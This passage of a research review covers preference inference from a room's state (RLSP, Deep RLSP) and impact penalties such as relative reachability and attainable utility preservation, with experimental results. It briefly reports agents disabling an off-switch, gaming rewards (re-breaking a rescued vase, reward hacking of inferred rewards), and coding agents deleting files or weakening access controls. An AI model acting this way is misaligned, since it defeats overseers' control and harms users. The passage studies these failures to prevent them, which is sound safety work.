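When the assumed time was too long, the robot still learned correctly what not to do. A vase that survives for 100 steps is stronger evidence of care than one that survives for ten, just as three crossings are stronger evidence than one. But a robot that assumes three crossings when there was only one will put the probability that Alice cares at 0.98 instead of 0.78. If she missed the vase only by luck, the robot would be confidently wrong and take a few unnecessary detours, which is usually less harmful than breaking a vase.

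Overestimating the time was more harmful when the robot had to infer a task. If Alice had collected only two apples in 100 steps, she could not have cared about them much, so the robot put little value on picking more. In the battery room, the only history that fitted had her waiting until the 98th step to put the battery in the train. Hardly any reward would lead someone to do that, so performance fell.

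At worst, the robot did about as well as it would have with the proxy alone. Shah and colleagues caution that this may be specific to their grid worlds. People make plans that last for months, and a robot that sees one partway through could infer preferences that make it act worse than if it had inferred none.

### Conflict with the written reward

The inferred weights are not meant to replace the proxy. RLSP assumes that Alice was optimising her reward when she produced the current state, so the weights it infers usually give that state the highest score. A robot that followed only these weights would tend to do nothing. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. Alice, however, usually asks for a change. If her room is messy, the inferred weights won't favour tidiness, even though she may have asked the robot to tidy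 it.

In the tests, Shah and colleagues simply added the two:

final weights = inferred weights + λ × proxy weights

A larger λ gives the task more weight relative to leaving the room alone. But the inferred weights also include whatever Alice was trying to do herself. Suppose the robot starts at the black door, where she had been going, and RLSP has inferred a weight of +0.2 for each time step there and −0.60 for a broken vase, as it would after one crossing. As before, Alice's proxy gives 1 for each step at the purple door, and the robot can spend four steps there if it goes round the vase or six if it goes straight through.

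| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Stay at the black door for all ten steps | 10 × 0.2 = 2 |
| Go round the vase | 4λ |
| Go through the vase | 6λ − 0.60 |

Going round beats staying only if λ is above 0.5, and it beats going through only if λ is below 0.3, so no value of λ produces the right behaviour. At 0.4 the robot stays where it is instead of following its instructions, and at 0.6 it breaks the vase. With the stronger evidence of three crossings, the weight on the vase is −1.29 and any λ between 0.50 and 0.64 works. Adding the rewards can therefore succeed, but the range of λ that works may be narrow or may not exist.

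Shah and colleagues also tried centring the prior for the inferred weights on the proxy, which looks more principled because the robot begins with what Alice wrote and updates it on what it sees. They point out that its assumption is false. Alice gives the robot a task because she wants something to change, so her proxy will differ predictably from the reward that explains the room as it is. In practice, this method and addition performed very similarly, with some sign that addition was slightly more robust.

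Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, treated conflict between sources as a sign that at least one must rest on a bad assumption. For example, one source might strongly imply that Alice wants cake and another that she wants avocado toast. Multiplying the two likelihoods, the standard Bayesian method for independent evidence, then gives every candidate reward function a very low score, and rescaling those scores can produce nonsense. They argued that the robot should instead become less certain about what Alice wants.

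Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, borrows the idea that a reward is evidence about good behaviour in a particular environment. The robot simulates how it would act under each of the two rewards, mixes the behaviours in a random proportion, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward that explains the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions produces a range of candidate rewards that lead to behaviour between those of the two originals. Krasheninnikov and colleagues proved that acting on any of these candidates earns at least as much true reward as acting on the worse of the two original rewards.

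The researchers tested their method in a small cooking world where flour could become dough or pasta, and dough could become cake or toast, all irreversibly. One reward favoured cake and the other toast. A sensible robot would make the dough, which both require, and then wait. The researchers combined each set of candidate rewards with a planner that avoids losing options, and varied the strength of the cake reward relative to the toast reward. Of the seven methods compared, the new method and a variant of it least often let the stronger reward overwhelm the weaker one, although the robot occasionally did nothing when using them.

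The drawback is that the method trusts whatever the two rewards agree on. When each reward strongly favoured either cake or toast and slightly favoured pasta, the method made dough and gave up the chance of pasta, which would be a mistake if both strong preferences were wrong. The variant, which considers each feature separately, kept the flour. These tests also give little evidence about inferring rewards from rooms, because the researchers wrote both conflicting rewards by hand. When they used RLSP to infer one reward from a room with a cake in it, the other reward also favoured cake.

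Shah instead recommends that the robot treat the inferred weights as a starting belief about what Alice wants and revise it as she gives instructions, corrects the robot or answers questions. An intact vase would then be a reason to be careful until she said otherwise. The robot could use the evidence from her proxy in the same way. Her proxy for the grassy garden left the robot undecided about lava, but if it later found a lava pit with a well-worn path leading round it, the path would suggest that she wants lava avoided.

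### Separating a person's task from her frame conditions

Much of the conflict would disappear if the robot could divide the inferred weights into two parts. One part would contain the task that Alice was pursuing, such as reaching the black door. The other would contain her frame conditions, such as keeping the vase intact. Shah and colleagues propose that the robot should then drop her task and add only the frame conditions to the proxy:

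final weights = frame weights + λ × proxy weights

In the two-door example, this removes the 0.2 for staying at the black door. With any positive λ below 0.3, the robot then goes around the vase to the purple door.

A single room doesn't show which reward weights belong to Alice's task and which belong to conditions she shares with other people. Alice was heading for the black door and avoided the vase, and both facts help explain what the robot sees. Shah and colleagues suggest looking at several people, or at one person whose task changes over time. If Alice goes to the black door and her flatmate goes to the kitchen, but neither breaks the vase, then it's likely that reaching those destinations is their separate tasks and keeping the vase intact is a condition they share.

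Researchers have since developed this idea mainly with demonstrations. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) use the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Their method looks for rewarding behaviour that an expert could have chosen but didn't, and infers that a constraint forbids it. With demonstrations of only one task, the method tends to forbid everything the expert did not do. They found that demonstrations of several tasks narrow down the constraints, because the expert may do in one task what they avoided in another. In simulation, the method worked on continuous control problems much larger than a grid world.

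*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) addresses the harder case where the agent doesn't know what reward each demonstrator was pursuing. This is closer to the situation of a household robot, which has to infer the tasks and the constraints together. The robot in Alice's house would have even less information, since it sees only the results of everyone's actions.

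The robot also can't fully rely on what people share to decide what to preserve. If everyone in the house makes coffee each morning, the robot could mistake making coffee for a frame condition and might stop to fill the pot on its way to the purple door. It could also mistake a rule that matters only to Alice, such as leaving the papers on her desk in their current order, for part of her task and discard it along with the task.

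## Reading states beyond small grid worlds

RLSP worked in Alice's room because the researchers gave it every state the room could be in, a short list of sensible features and the exact rules by which the room changes. Nobody could write all of that down for a real house. Lindner and Shah therefore extended it into Deep RLSP, which learns its features from data and samples likely histories instead of summing over every possible one. They tested it in 2021 on simulated bodies whose joint positions and speeds vary continuously, so no computer could list all the states.

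### Simulating backwards and then forwards

Deep RLSP simulates backward in time as well as forward. The backward simulation uses two learned models. An inverse policy takes a state and estimates which action the person took just before it. An inverse dynamics model takes that action and the state and estimates the previous state. Alternating between the two produces a plausible history that ends in the observed state.

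The preparation needs no human input in most tasks. A program acts at random in a simulator, and the recording is used to train the inverse dynamics model and to learn the features. The features are 30 numbers that a neural network computes from each state, trained so that a second network can rebuild the state from them. The reward is still a weighted sum of features. Lindner and Shah learn the features separately because one observed state contains too little information to determine both the features and their weights.

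The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy that acts as a noisily rational person with the current weights would, and an inverse policy to match.
2. Simulate backwards from the observed state and average the features along the way.
3. Simulate forwards, with the policy, from the states where those histories begin, and average the features again.
4. Change the weights in proportion to the difference:

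change in weights ∝ backward features − forward features

In the earlier example with one crossing and one detour, the vase is intact in every backward history, while the first forward simulations contain 0.73 broken vases on average. The difference is −0.73, which matches the exact gradient. The weights stop changing once the backward and forward simulations agree on average.

Lindner and Shah dropped the correction for luck that the exact method uses, because it takes a lot of computation and averages out to zero. Dropping it probably does little harm in a simulator that is almost deterministic, but it could matter in a house where a gust has scattered Alice's papers. They also kept the histories short, because small errors in the inverse dynamics model accumulate. They started with one step and worked up to ten, and found that histories of up to 30 steps gave worse results. Ten steps may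 be enough to show how a body got into a pose, but an intact vase is strong evidence only because Alice has had many chances to break it, and most of those chances would fall outside such a short history.

The method still needs known dynamics, because it runs its forward simulation in the simulator. When the researchers replaced the simulator with a learned model, the inferred reward and policy worked inside that model but not in the actual environment.

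### Returns on the running, hopping and balancing tasks

In each task, a policy trained on the true reward stood in for the person. Lindner and Shah took 1, 10 or 50 states from its behaviour and gave Deep RLSP only those states. They then trained a new policy on the inferred reward and scored that policy with the true reward.

They compared this with a much simpler method that ignores the past and rewards the agent for having features similar to those of the observed states. They also ran GAIL, the imitation method, giving it the action and the next state as well. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard errors. The hopper's scores come from a version of the task that penalises a fall instead of ending the attempt.

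| Task | Observed states | Policy trained on true reward | Deep RLSP | Similarity to observed states | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1 | 1,000 | 303 ± 299 | 6 ± 2 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| Cheetah runs forward | 1 | 13,236 | 4,591 ± 2,073 | 6,466 ± 3,343 | −288 ± 55 |
| Cheetah runs forward | 10 | 13,236 | 6,917 ± 421 | 6,245 ± 2,352 | −296 ± 172 |
| Cheetah runs backward | 10 | 13,361 | 7,917 ± 249 | 12,829 ± 651 | −283 ± 45 |
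| Hopper moves forward | 10 | 3,363 | 2,998 ± 62 | 3,103 ± 64 | 784 ± 229 |

Given a single state, Deep RLSP earned about 35% of the reference return for running forward. The pendulum result is weaker than its average suggests, because a standard error of 299 over three runs means that one run scored about 900 and the other two scored almost nothing. Random actions drop the pendulum almost at once, so the researchers also helped Deep RLSP by adding recordings of an expert balancing the pendulum to the data used to learn the features and the inverse dynamics.

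The simple method beat Deep RLSP in nine of the fifteen comparisons. On running backward, it reached 96% of the reference return, compared with 59% for Deep RLSP. Lindner and Shah conclude that one state specifies running very well. The state includes the speed of every joint, so an agent that seeks out similar states more or less has to run. On these tasks, reconstructing the past added little or even made results worse.

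Reconstructing the past mattered more for balancing on one front leg and moving in big leaps, two skills that are hard to describe in a reward. An algorithm that discovers skills by itself had produced both, and Deep RLSP again saw only sampled states. From one state, it learned to balance and move slowly forward, although it sometimes fell on its back. The similarity method produced nothing like either skill. GAIL, given one transition, balanced on the front leg and head but barely moved. Leaping was harder. Deep RLSP hopped erratically after seeing one state but matched the original fairly closely after seeing 50. These judgments come from watching videos, because the one numerical measure of resemblance the researchers tried was inconclusive.

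Lindner and Shah also trained new policies on the rewards inferred from the two skills. These policies were trained more thoroughly than the ones Deep RLSP had produced while inferring the rewards, but they performed worse. The leaping cheetah jumped very erratically, and the balancing one tended to fall over or do forward flips. Each reward could guide only an agent that optimised it weakly, so inferred rewards are open to reward hacking too.

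### Side effects remained in the grid worlds

None of these continuous tasks involved avoiding a side effect. The cheetah had nothing to break and no written reward that could conflict with the inferred one. The "human" and the "robot" were also the same body, as Lindner and Shah point out, so the agent could copy the policy it had inferred. A household robot would have to do its own task while respecting what Alice protects. Lindner and Shah left safety constraints, such as not breaking the vase, to future work.

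Their only tests of side effects repeated the grid worlds of Shah and colleagues, again with hand-made features, because nothing in the data would lead a network to treat the purple door differently from any other location. With those features, Deep RLSP behaved as the exact algorithm had. The robot went round the nearby vase, left the train intact, delivered the battery and picked apples, and it learned nothing significant about the far-away vase.

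The similarity method did badly here. It gave a positive weight to the one battery in the observed state, so the robot would not use the battery to keep the train running. In the apple test, it also rewarded the robot for staying where it was, and the robot avoided the farthest tree. It failed in the vase test because the feature counted broken vases. There were none, so the feature's weight was zero, and counting intact vases would probably have fixed this. The battery test is a stronger argument for simulating the past than the vase test, since the right answer depended on what Alice had used the battery for.

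Even these successes relied on knowledge a designer wouldn't have. The researchers knew that the written reward alone would produce bad behaviour, so they raised the weight on the inferred reward from zero until the robot's behaviour changed. Alice would not know that her reward had a fault, so she could not tell when the weight was high enough.

Learning useful features would also be harder in a real room. In the continuous tasks, the network took a list of joint positions and speeds that was shorter than the 30 features it produced. It didn't have to find a vase in a camera image or tell whether it was cracked. Lindner and Shah thought their approach was unlikely to work for real robots without better learned models. They also noted that a real room reflects the actions of many people, while their method assumes one.

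### Robots that learn where things go

Robotics researchers have studied a related problem using arrangements made by real people. A robot that tidies a house has to know where each object belongs, and Alice's shelves already show much of this. An early study, *Learning Object Arrangements in 3D Scenes using Human Context* (Jiang, Lim and Saxena, 2012), used arranged scenes with no people in them to learn likely human poses together with the positions of objects. For example, a remote control should be within reach of someone on the sofa. In tests on 20 rooms and 19 types of object, taking people's poses into account improved the arrangements.

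Later systems learned the tastes of a particular person. For *My House, My Rules*, Kapelyukh and Johns (2021) had 75 people arrange scenes in a 3D simulator, including a dining table and an office desk. Their system, NeatNet, reduces one person's arrangements to a short list of numbers, then uses that list and the objects' names to predict where each object should go. Because the list is short, training favours preferences that affect many objects, such as those that come from being left-handed. They trained NeatNet on arrangements from 67 people and tested it on those from the other eight.

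In one test, they hid an object from a person's dining table and had the system predict where it belonged.

| Method | Error for the fork (cm) | Error for the plate (cm) | Average over four objects (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position among training users | 15.1 | 1.6 | 10.4 |
| NeatNet without the person's preferences | 15.0 | 2.9 | 11.1 |
| NeatNet | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Almost everyone puts the plate in the same place, so its position is no evidence about Alice in particular. The fork's position apparently varies with handedness, and the rest of the table shows whether Alice is left-handed or right-handed.

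The test users also scored whole arrangements for tidiness from 0 to 10. They gave Kapelyukh and Johns's reconstructions of scenes the system had seen 8.8 on average, compared with 8.5 for exact copies of their own arrangements. The system probably corrected small slips in each person's arrangement using what it had learned from other people's. For an abstract scene that the user had not shown the system, the predicted arrangement scored 9.7, compared with 5.9 for a copy of a random other person's arrangement. With only eight test users, the small differences mean little, but the benefit of personalisation is large.

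Unlike RLSP, NeatNet compares Alice's arrangement with other people's, without modeling how she produced it or what else she could have done. This takes much less computation and requires no model of the room's dynamics. However, the method cannot separate what she chose from what merely happened. That was not a problem in the experiment, because Kapelyukh and Johns had asked everyone to submit a tidy arrangement. But a real desk also holds things nobody has put away yet, such as last night's mugs. Lindner and Shah give the case of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so the mess shows little about how clean he would like it to be.

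Predicting an object's position also doesn't show how much that position matters. If Alice always keeps a glass at the back of a shelf, the robot can learn to put it there, but it can't learn whether moving it would annoy her slightly or ruin something irreplaceable. RLSP gets some evidence of how strong her preference is from the effort she spent and the number of chances she had to act differently.

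### Arrangements with more than one right answer

A half-arranged room is closer to the situation of Alice's robot. *ConSOR* (2023) infers the organising style from the objects already in place and places new objects to match, with no stated goal. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, tested this approach alongside methods that learn from a person's earlier arrangements. They hired 72 people online to arrange household objects in simulated pantries, fridges, bathroom cabinets, dressers and display shelves. Each person made six arrangements of different objects in the same place. They then removed objects from one arrangement and had each system put them back, with the person's other five arrangements as evidence.

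Systems that used both the current scene and earlier arrangements did better than those that used only one. The researchers' system, which uses a language model, reproduced people's arrangements best. When 108 online raters ranked the results, it came in the top two for all three categories of furniture.

The most useful finding for inference from a single state is that people's arrangements were looser and more varied than the sorting rules researchers had previously written to imitate them. When shelves were identical, people paid more attention to which objects belonged together than to which shelf they were on. Someone might keep all the mugs together but not mind whether they were on the left or the right.

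One snapshot can't show that kind of indifference. Suppose Alice keeps the peanut butter on either of two shelves, choosing at random each time. A robot that sees one arrangement will find the jar on one shelf and may conclude that it belongs there. In five independent arrangements, the jar would appear on each shelf at least once with probability 15/16. The robot could therefore correct its mistake by seeing the same place several times, which should be easy for a robot that stays in the home.

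Even several arrangements may still not show why someone put an object where it is. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes that people organise objects by spatial practicality, habitual convenience, semantic coherence (keeping related things together) and commonsense appropriateness. A mug beside the kettle could be there because that is where Alice makes tea, or because she likes to keep tea things together. Either reason would produce the same kitchen until she moves the kettle to another room.

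The most recent work has also begun to address what a robot should leave alone. In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026), the robot decides whether to place an object at all before deciding where, and the robot consults a language model when its learned preferences are uncertain. *EgoAsk* (2026) includes ownership and emotional value among the things a household robot needs to know about each user's belongings, though the way objects are arranged may give little sign of either. Lindner and Shah ask whether a robot should throw away a business card with a piece of gum on it, or whether the card might have sentimental value. The robot could not tell from a photograph of the desk.

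### How people reconstruct what happened

Tidying robots can do without a reconstruction of the past, but people seem to rely on one. The cookie-crumb experiments of Lopez-Brau and colleagues are the most direct evidence. Their model has the same structure as RLSP, with an unseen path in the middle:

P(crumbs | door, goal) = sum over paths of P(crumbs | path) × P(path | door, goal)

The last factor assumes that people walk efficiently to their goals. The other assumes that a person is equally likely to drop the crumbs anywhere along the path. Suppose the only efficient path to a desk is 5 squares long, the only efficient path to a sofa is 10 squares long, and the pile lies on both. Someone going to the desk would drop the crumbs on that square with probability 1/5, and someone going to the sofa with probability 1/10. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the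 person was going to the desk is now 2/3.

Their original experiment was one of four.

| Task | Participants | Pictures | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the door and goal from one pile of crumbs | 40 | 23 | 0.94 |
| The same, with a record of nine earlier visits | 160 | 16 | 0.91 |
| Draw the path the person took | 40 | 23 | 0.86 |
| Judge from two piles whether one or two people were there | 40 | 15 | 0.76 |

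The figure for the drawings compares the doors and goals in the paths people drew with the model's predictions. Those doors and goals also correlated at 0.89 with the judgments of people in the original experiment, who had not drawn anything. This supports the claim that people make their judgments by imagining a path. In the last task, people had to weigh one reconstructed path against two. The model fitted their judgments less well there, and the correlation is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.91).

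People don't seem to just pick whatever is closest to the crumbs. The researchers tested this simpler explanation with a statistical model that used the distances to the doors and goals and the number of doors. Even though they fitted the model to the participants' own answers, its predictions correlated with people's judgments at only 0.49 in the original task and 0.19 in the task with two piles. The model had few pictures to learn from, so it was not a very strong comparison, but the researchers had also designed the rooms so that the nearest goal was often wrong.

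The experiments support only part of the inference that Alice's robot has to make. Participants had to work out where someone had gone, but not what that person cared about. No room contained anything like a vase that the visitor might have taken trouble to avoid. Participants also knew from the start that somebody had been there. Lopez-Brau and colleagues acknowledge that richer mental states and more realistic scenes remain untested. The correlations also use average judgments, which can fit a model well even when individuals disagree.

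Research with children comes a little closer to inferring preferences. According to Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, children who see a dresser with some drawers open and others closed can infer whether someone was searching or just playing, and how sure the person was of where to look. A Bayesian model also predicts these judgments well.

Children also have some grasp of which actions leave a trace. Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger studied this in *What happened here?* (2021), as part of how children infer actions from indirect evidence. If a cup stands upside down over a heap of rice, anyone who lifts it and puts it back will probably leave grains outside. Someone who does the same with a cup covering a few large rocks may leave no sign. A clean table is therefore evidence that nobody lifted the rice cup, but not that nobody lifted the rock cup. Alice's robot needs the same knowledge to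 recognize that an intact vase is informative and an unmarked carpet is not.

People do not always reconstruct events, however. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner point out that someone who sees a messy room may call its owner disorganised without imagining any particular action. People can also remember a conclusion they once had to reason out, so they know at once what an object means when they see it again. A robot might use similar shortcuts for familiar objects and run the computationally demanding simulation only for unfamiliar ones.

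People also arrange objects to communicate. They leave a small item on a seat to show that it is taken, or keep others off a path by placing an object there that anyone could step over. RLSP can't account for this, because it assumes that Alice changes the room only because of how she wants the room itself to be. If she put a chair in a doorway to keep visitors out, RLSP might infer that she likes having a chair there, and the robot would then go through the doorway, taking care not to disturb the chair.

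## The view that an agent should limit change without inferring values

In the battery test, RLSP wrongly inferred that Alice disliked spare batteries, and the robot had no way to detect the mistake. Any method that infers preferences can make undetected mistakes like this. Researchers who favour impact penalties would rather the robot didn't rely on inferred preferences. If it avoids changes it can't undo, Alice will still have her batteries when she finds out what it got wrong.

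In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) described reward design as a cycle in which designers write a reward, see what the agent does and correct the reward. Little is lost if a factory robot goes to the wrong place before they fix its reward, but if it breaks expensive equipment, the correction comes too late. Such accidents also tend to interfere with many goals at once. Spilt paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and the designers' real goal may well be one of them. Turner and colleagues concluded that an agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if it doesn't know anything about that goal.

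Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, add that inverse reward design assumes the written reward is correct for the training environment, so it would not catch damage that Alice overlooked in her tests. They also expected RLSP to interfere with changes that happen by themselves, because it treats the starting state as the standard. In the train test among Shah and colleagues' tests, however, RLSP let the train run. But the two penalties in those tests protected the far-away vase, which RLSP broke for lack of evidence.

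### Relative reachability

An impact penalty compares the current state with a baseline, and the robot maximises

task reward − λ × deviation from the baseline

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues prefer this to a strict ban on irreversible changes because some tasks require them. A robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, and a large enough task reward will outweigh the penalty for doing so. A robot that would save only a step or two by breaking a vase should go round it.

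Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is based on how easily the robot can get from one state to another:

R(x; y) = highest achievable average of γ^(number of steps from x to y)

With γ slightly below 1, distant states count as less reachable. With γ equal to 1, R is simply the best chance of ever getting there. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all states:

deviation = average over states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

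Suppose Alice's room has two vases, γ is 1, and the possible states divide equally into four groups: both vases intact, only the left one, only the right one, and neither. While both are intact, the robot can reach every state. Breaking one puts half the states out of reach, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking both puts three quarters out of reach, for a deviation of 0.75. An older measure, based only on whether the robot could return to the baseline, would give 1 in both cases, so a robot that had to break one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

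In the first example, breaking the vase raised Alice's written reward from 4 to 6. A single penalty of 0.5λ makes the robot take the detour whenever λ is above 4. But the penalty halves with each further vase. Breaking the tenth adds only 1/1,024 to the deviation, although Alice may value that vase as much as the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, and learning the weights from human feedback. This could correct the problem, but the penalty would no longer be independent of people's values.

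### What the agent compares its action with

The choice of baseline affects the robot's behaviour as much as the measure does. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in grid worlds, two of which have a conveyor belt. In one, the belt carries sushi to a person who eats it, and the robot should leave the sushi alone. In the other, the robot earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. These are the results for relative reachability with γ at 0.99, on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is the unwanted behaviour.

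| Baseline | Compares the current state with | Sushi | Rescued vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state when the robot began | 0 | Good |
| Inaction | The state if the robot had never acted | Near 1 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | The state if the robot had skipped its last action | Near 1 | Good |

With the starting state as its baseline, the robot took the sushi off the belt to stop a person from eating it, which would have been an irreversible change. The inaction baseline removed that incentive, since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. The robot took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to break. Stepwise inaction penalizes each change only once, when the robot makes it, so the robot gains nothing by putting the vase back.

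Stepwise inaction works badly when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. At any moment, a driver who does nothing will crash, so the penalty doesn't discourage spilling coffee in the car.

The scores also make the penalties look better than they are, because for every penalty in every test the researchers chose the λ that did best on a hidden measure of the designer's true preferences.

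### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalises any change in how well it could pursue each of them:

penalty = sum over auxiliary rewards of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|

Here Q is the total auxiliary reward the agent could earn by taking that action now and then pursuing that reward as well as possible. The agent subtracts λ × penalty / scale from its task reward, where the scale is the sum of the Q values for doing nothing.

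Suppose there are three auxiliary rewards, and the robot could earn 10, 8 and 6 from them after doing nothing, or 4, 8 and 8 after rolling over the vase. The changes are 6, 0 and 2, so the penalty is 8. The scale is 24, the sum of the three do-nothing values. With λ at 0.67, the robot loses 0.67 × 8/24, or about 0.22, from its task reward.

The robot is also penalised for the rise from 6 to 8. Turner and colleagues included gains in the penalty because, if people are about to switch the robot off, disabling the switch increases what it can achieve. A penalty on losses alone would let it do this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also stop an agent from making improvements that people want.

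In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five grid worlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a box in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, undoing a rescue and blocking a pallet on its way to somebody. Attainable utility preservation passed all five tests, the original relative reachability passed three, and an agent with no penalty passed two. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five as well if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains, so the result supports those two choices more than replacing states with goals.

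The auxiliary rewards were random, and as few as five were enough. This supports the claim that protecting arbitrary goals often protects the goal that matters, at least in small grids where a wedged box interferes with a large share of possible goals.

When the penalty was too strong, the agent did no useful work. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, and with it every chance of earning auxiliary reward. The penalty, before being weighted by λ, then equalled the scale it was divided by. This left the agent a total of 1 − λ for finishing, so it never finished when λ was above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does its job. Unlike the tuning in the 2018 tests, this doesn't require the designer to know the true reward.

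### Preserving future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derived a similar method from a simpler idea. Side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. If it breaks the vase now, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The agent therefore receives an extra reward for still being able to reach possible future goals, all of them equally likely:

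extra reward ∝ average over future tasks of γ^(steps needed)

On its own, this gives the robot a reason to take food away from someone who is about to eat it, since a future task might need the food. To prevent this, the researchers imagine a reference agent that has done nothing so far, and they reward the robot only once both have reached the goal. When every action has a certain outcome, the robot's credit for a task is

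min(γ^(robot's steps), γ^(reference agent's steps))

If the food would have been eaten anyway, the reference agent cannot reach any goal that requires it. The robot therefore gets no reward for such goals and has no reason to save the food.

They compared this with rewarding the robot for being able to return to its starting state. In two of the tests, the robot had to collect coins in a maze without pushing boxes where it couldn't retrieve them. The figures for future tasks come from a neural network that estimated the extra reward, because the exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes.

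| Extra reward | Interference with sushi | Side effects, two boxes | Side effects, three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 0.64 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with reference agent | 0.05 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the robot rewarded for returning to the start lost that reward when it collected its first coin, and then ignored the boxes. The future-tasks robot could still lose some of its extra reward after collecting a coin. The researchers set the strength of that extra reward as high as they could while the robot still did its task, so they didn't need to know the hidden preferences either.

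The reference agent has been inactive from the beginning, as in the inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues defend this choice with the example of a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in a wind that will knock over a vase. Under a stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized for opening the door, but from then on the baseline includes the broken vase, so the robot has no reason to close the door behind it. The inaction baseline gives it a reason to do so by comparing it with a robot that never left.

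But the same baseline led the other robot to put the rescued vase back on the belt. In both cases the robot undoes its own effect. Alice wants the door closed but doesn't want the vase back on the belt, and distance from a baseline can't distinguish the two cases.

### Penalties on language-model agents

Agents built on language models now face a practical version of the vase problem. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent finishes an ordinary task but also deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls. Researchers still rarely apply impact penalties directly to such agents.

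In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted attainable utility preservation to an agent playing text adventures that involve moral choices. Five smaller language models score each possible action, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a cautious default action. The penalty's weight, λ, rises after each step in which the agent commits an avoidable violation and falls after each step in which it doesn't, which keeps the long-run violation rate near a chosen target. In one game, an agent with no penalty committed violations on 21.5% of steps and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 10%, the violation rate was 10.9% and the average reward was 49.0. An agent that always took the default action committed no violations and earned an average reward of 35.0.

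The formula is close to Turner and colleagues', but it is no longer neutral about values, because the five models evaluate harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust, and the default is whichever action involves the fewest violations. The experiment provides good evidence that the penalty can be adjusted during use, but it does not show that random goals would work as well.

Other designers keep the concern with reversibility but drop the general formula. *POLAR* (2026) searches for a sequence of actions that would undo a proposed tool call, scores how reversible the call is, and uses the score to decide whether to block it. The search relies on a hand-written description of what each tool does. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, have designers label each tool and require the agent to get confirmation before any "destructive" call. Sending an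 email counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message. That label depends on knowing what matters to people. The models they trained learned to ask before using familiar destructive tools, but did so much less often with tools they hadn't seen.

### Three aims that are hard to meet together

Shah argues that this return of values is to be expected. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019) announced two posts by Shah about RLSP, and in the second he named three aims for an impact penalty: preventing catastrophe, letting the agent do what people want, and staying neutral about values. He thinks it will be hard to design one penalty that meets all three.

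Safety and neutrality are easy to achieve together. If the task is worth at most 1 and doing nothing is worth 0, a penalty of 2 on every action fully achieves both, but the agent never does anything. Shah worries that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation have a milder version of this problem at every setting of the penalty weight, λ. A small λ permits disasters, a large one prevents useful work, and a value in between may do some of both.

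In one thought experiment, people care above all that humans remain the best players of board games. They would see a program that beats every Go champion as a catastrophe, though most people in our world see it as an achievement. A penalty on change that ignores values has to treat the program the same way in both worlds, so it either allows the catastrophe or blocks the achievement.

Defenders of penalties can reply that a penalty doesn't need to satisfy every imaginable set of values. One that stops an agent from taking power away from people would be valuable even if it failed to prevent some unusual harms. Defenders have also called it premature to reject the approach just because its early formulas were too strict. Shah's claim covers all possible penalties, and he concedes that he hasn't proved it. But Krakovna, who developed two of the methods above, largely agrees with him. In an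 interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the host asked her what distinguishes a hurricane that someone steers into a city from other effects on the weather, apart from how much people care. She answered that a measure probably can't be both useful and independent of values.

An agent that infers preferences is no longer neutral about values, but it can make changes that people want. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a robot that is asked for coffee. If it were penalized for changing its environment, it might buy a cup, because making one would affect the water and the coffee maker. A robot that had inferred what people use a coffee maker for would not have that reason to avoid using it.

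### What would prevent a catastrophe

A reader of Shah's second post objected that preventing catastrophe is the whole point of impact penalties, and asked which part of an agent using RLSP would prevent it. Shah replied that this depended more on the rest of the agent than on RLSP. He said that, if pressed, he would make RLSP part of an agent that follows human norms and so does nothing too drastic, but he had no account of how the method would lead to safe AI. He wanted to prevent some bad outcomes and learn more about people's preferences without giving them extra work.

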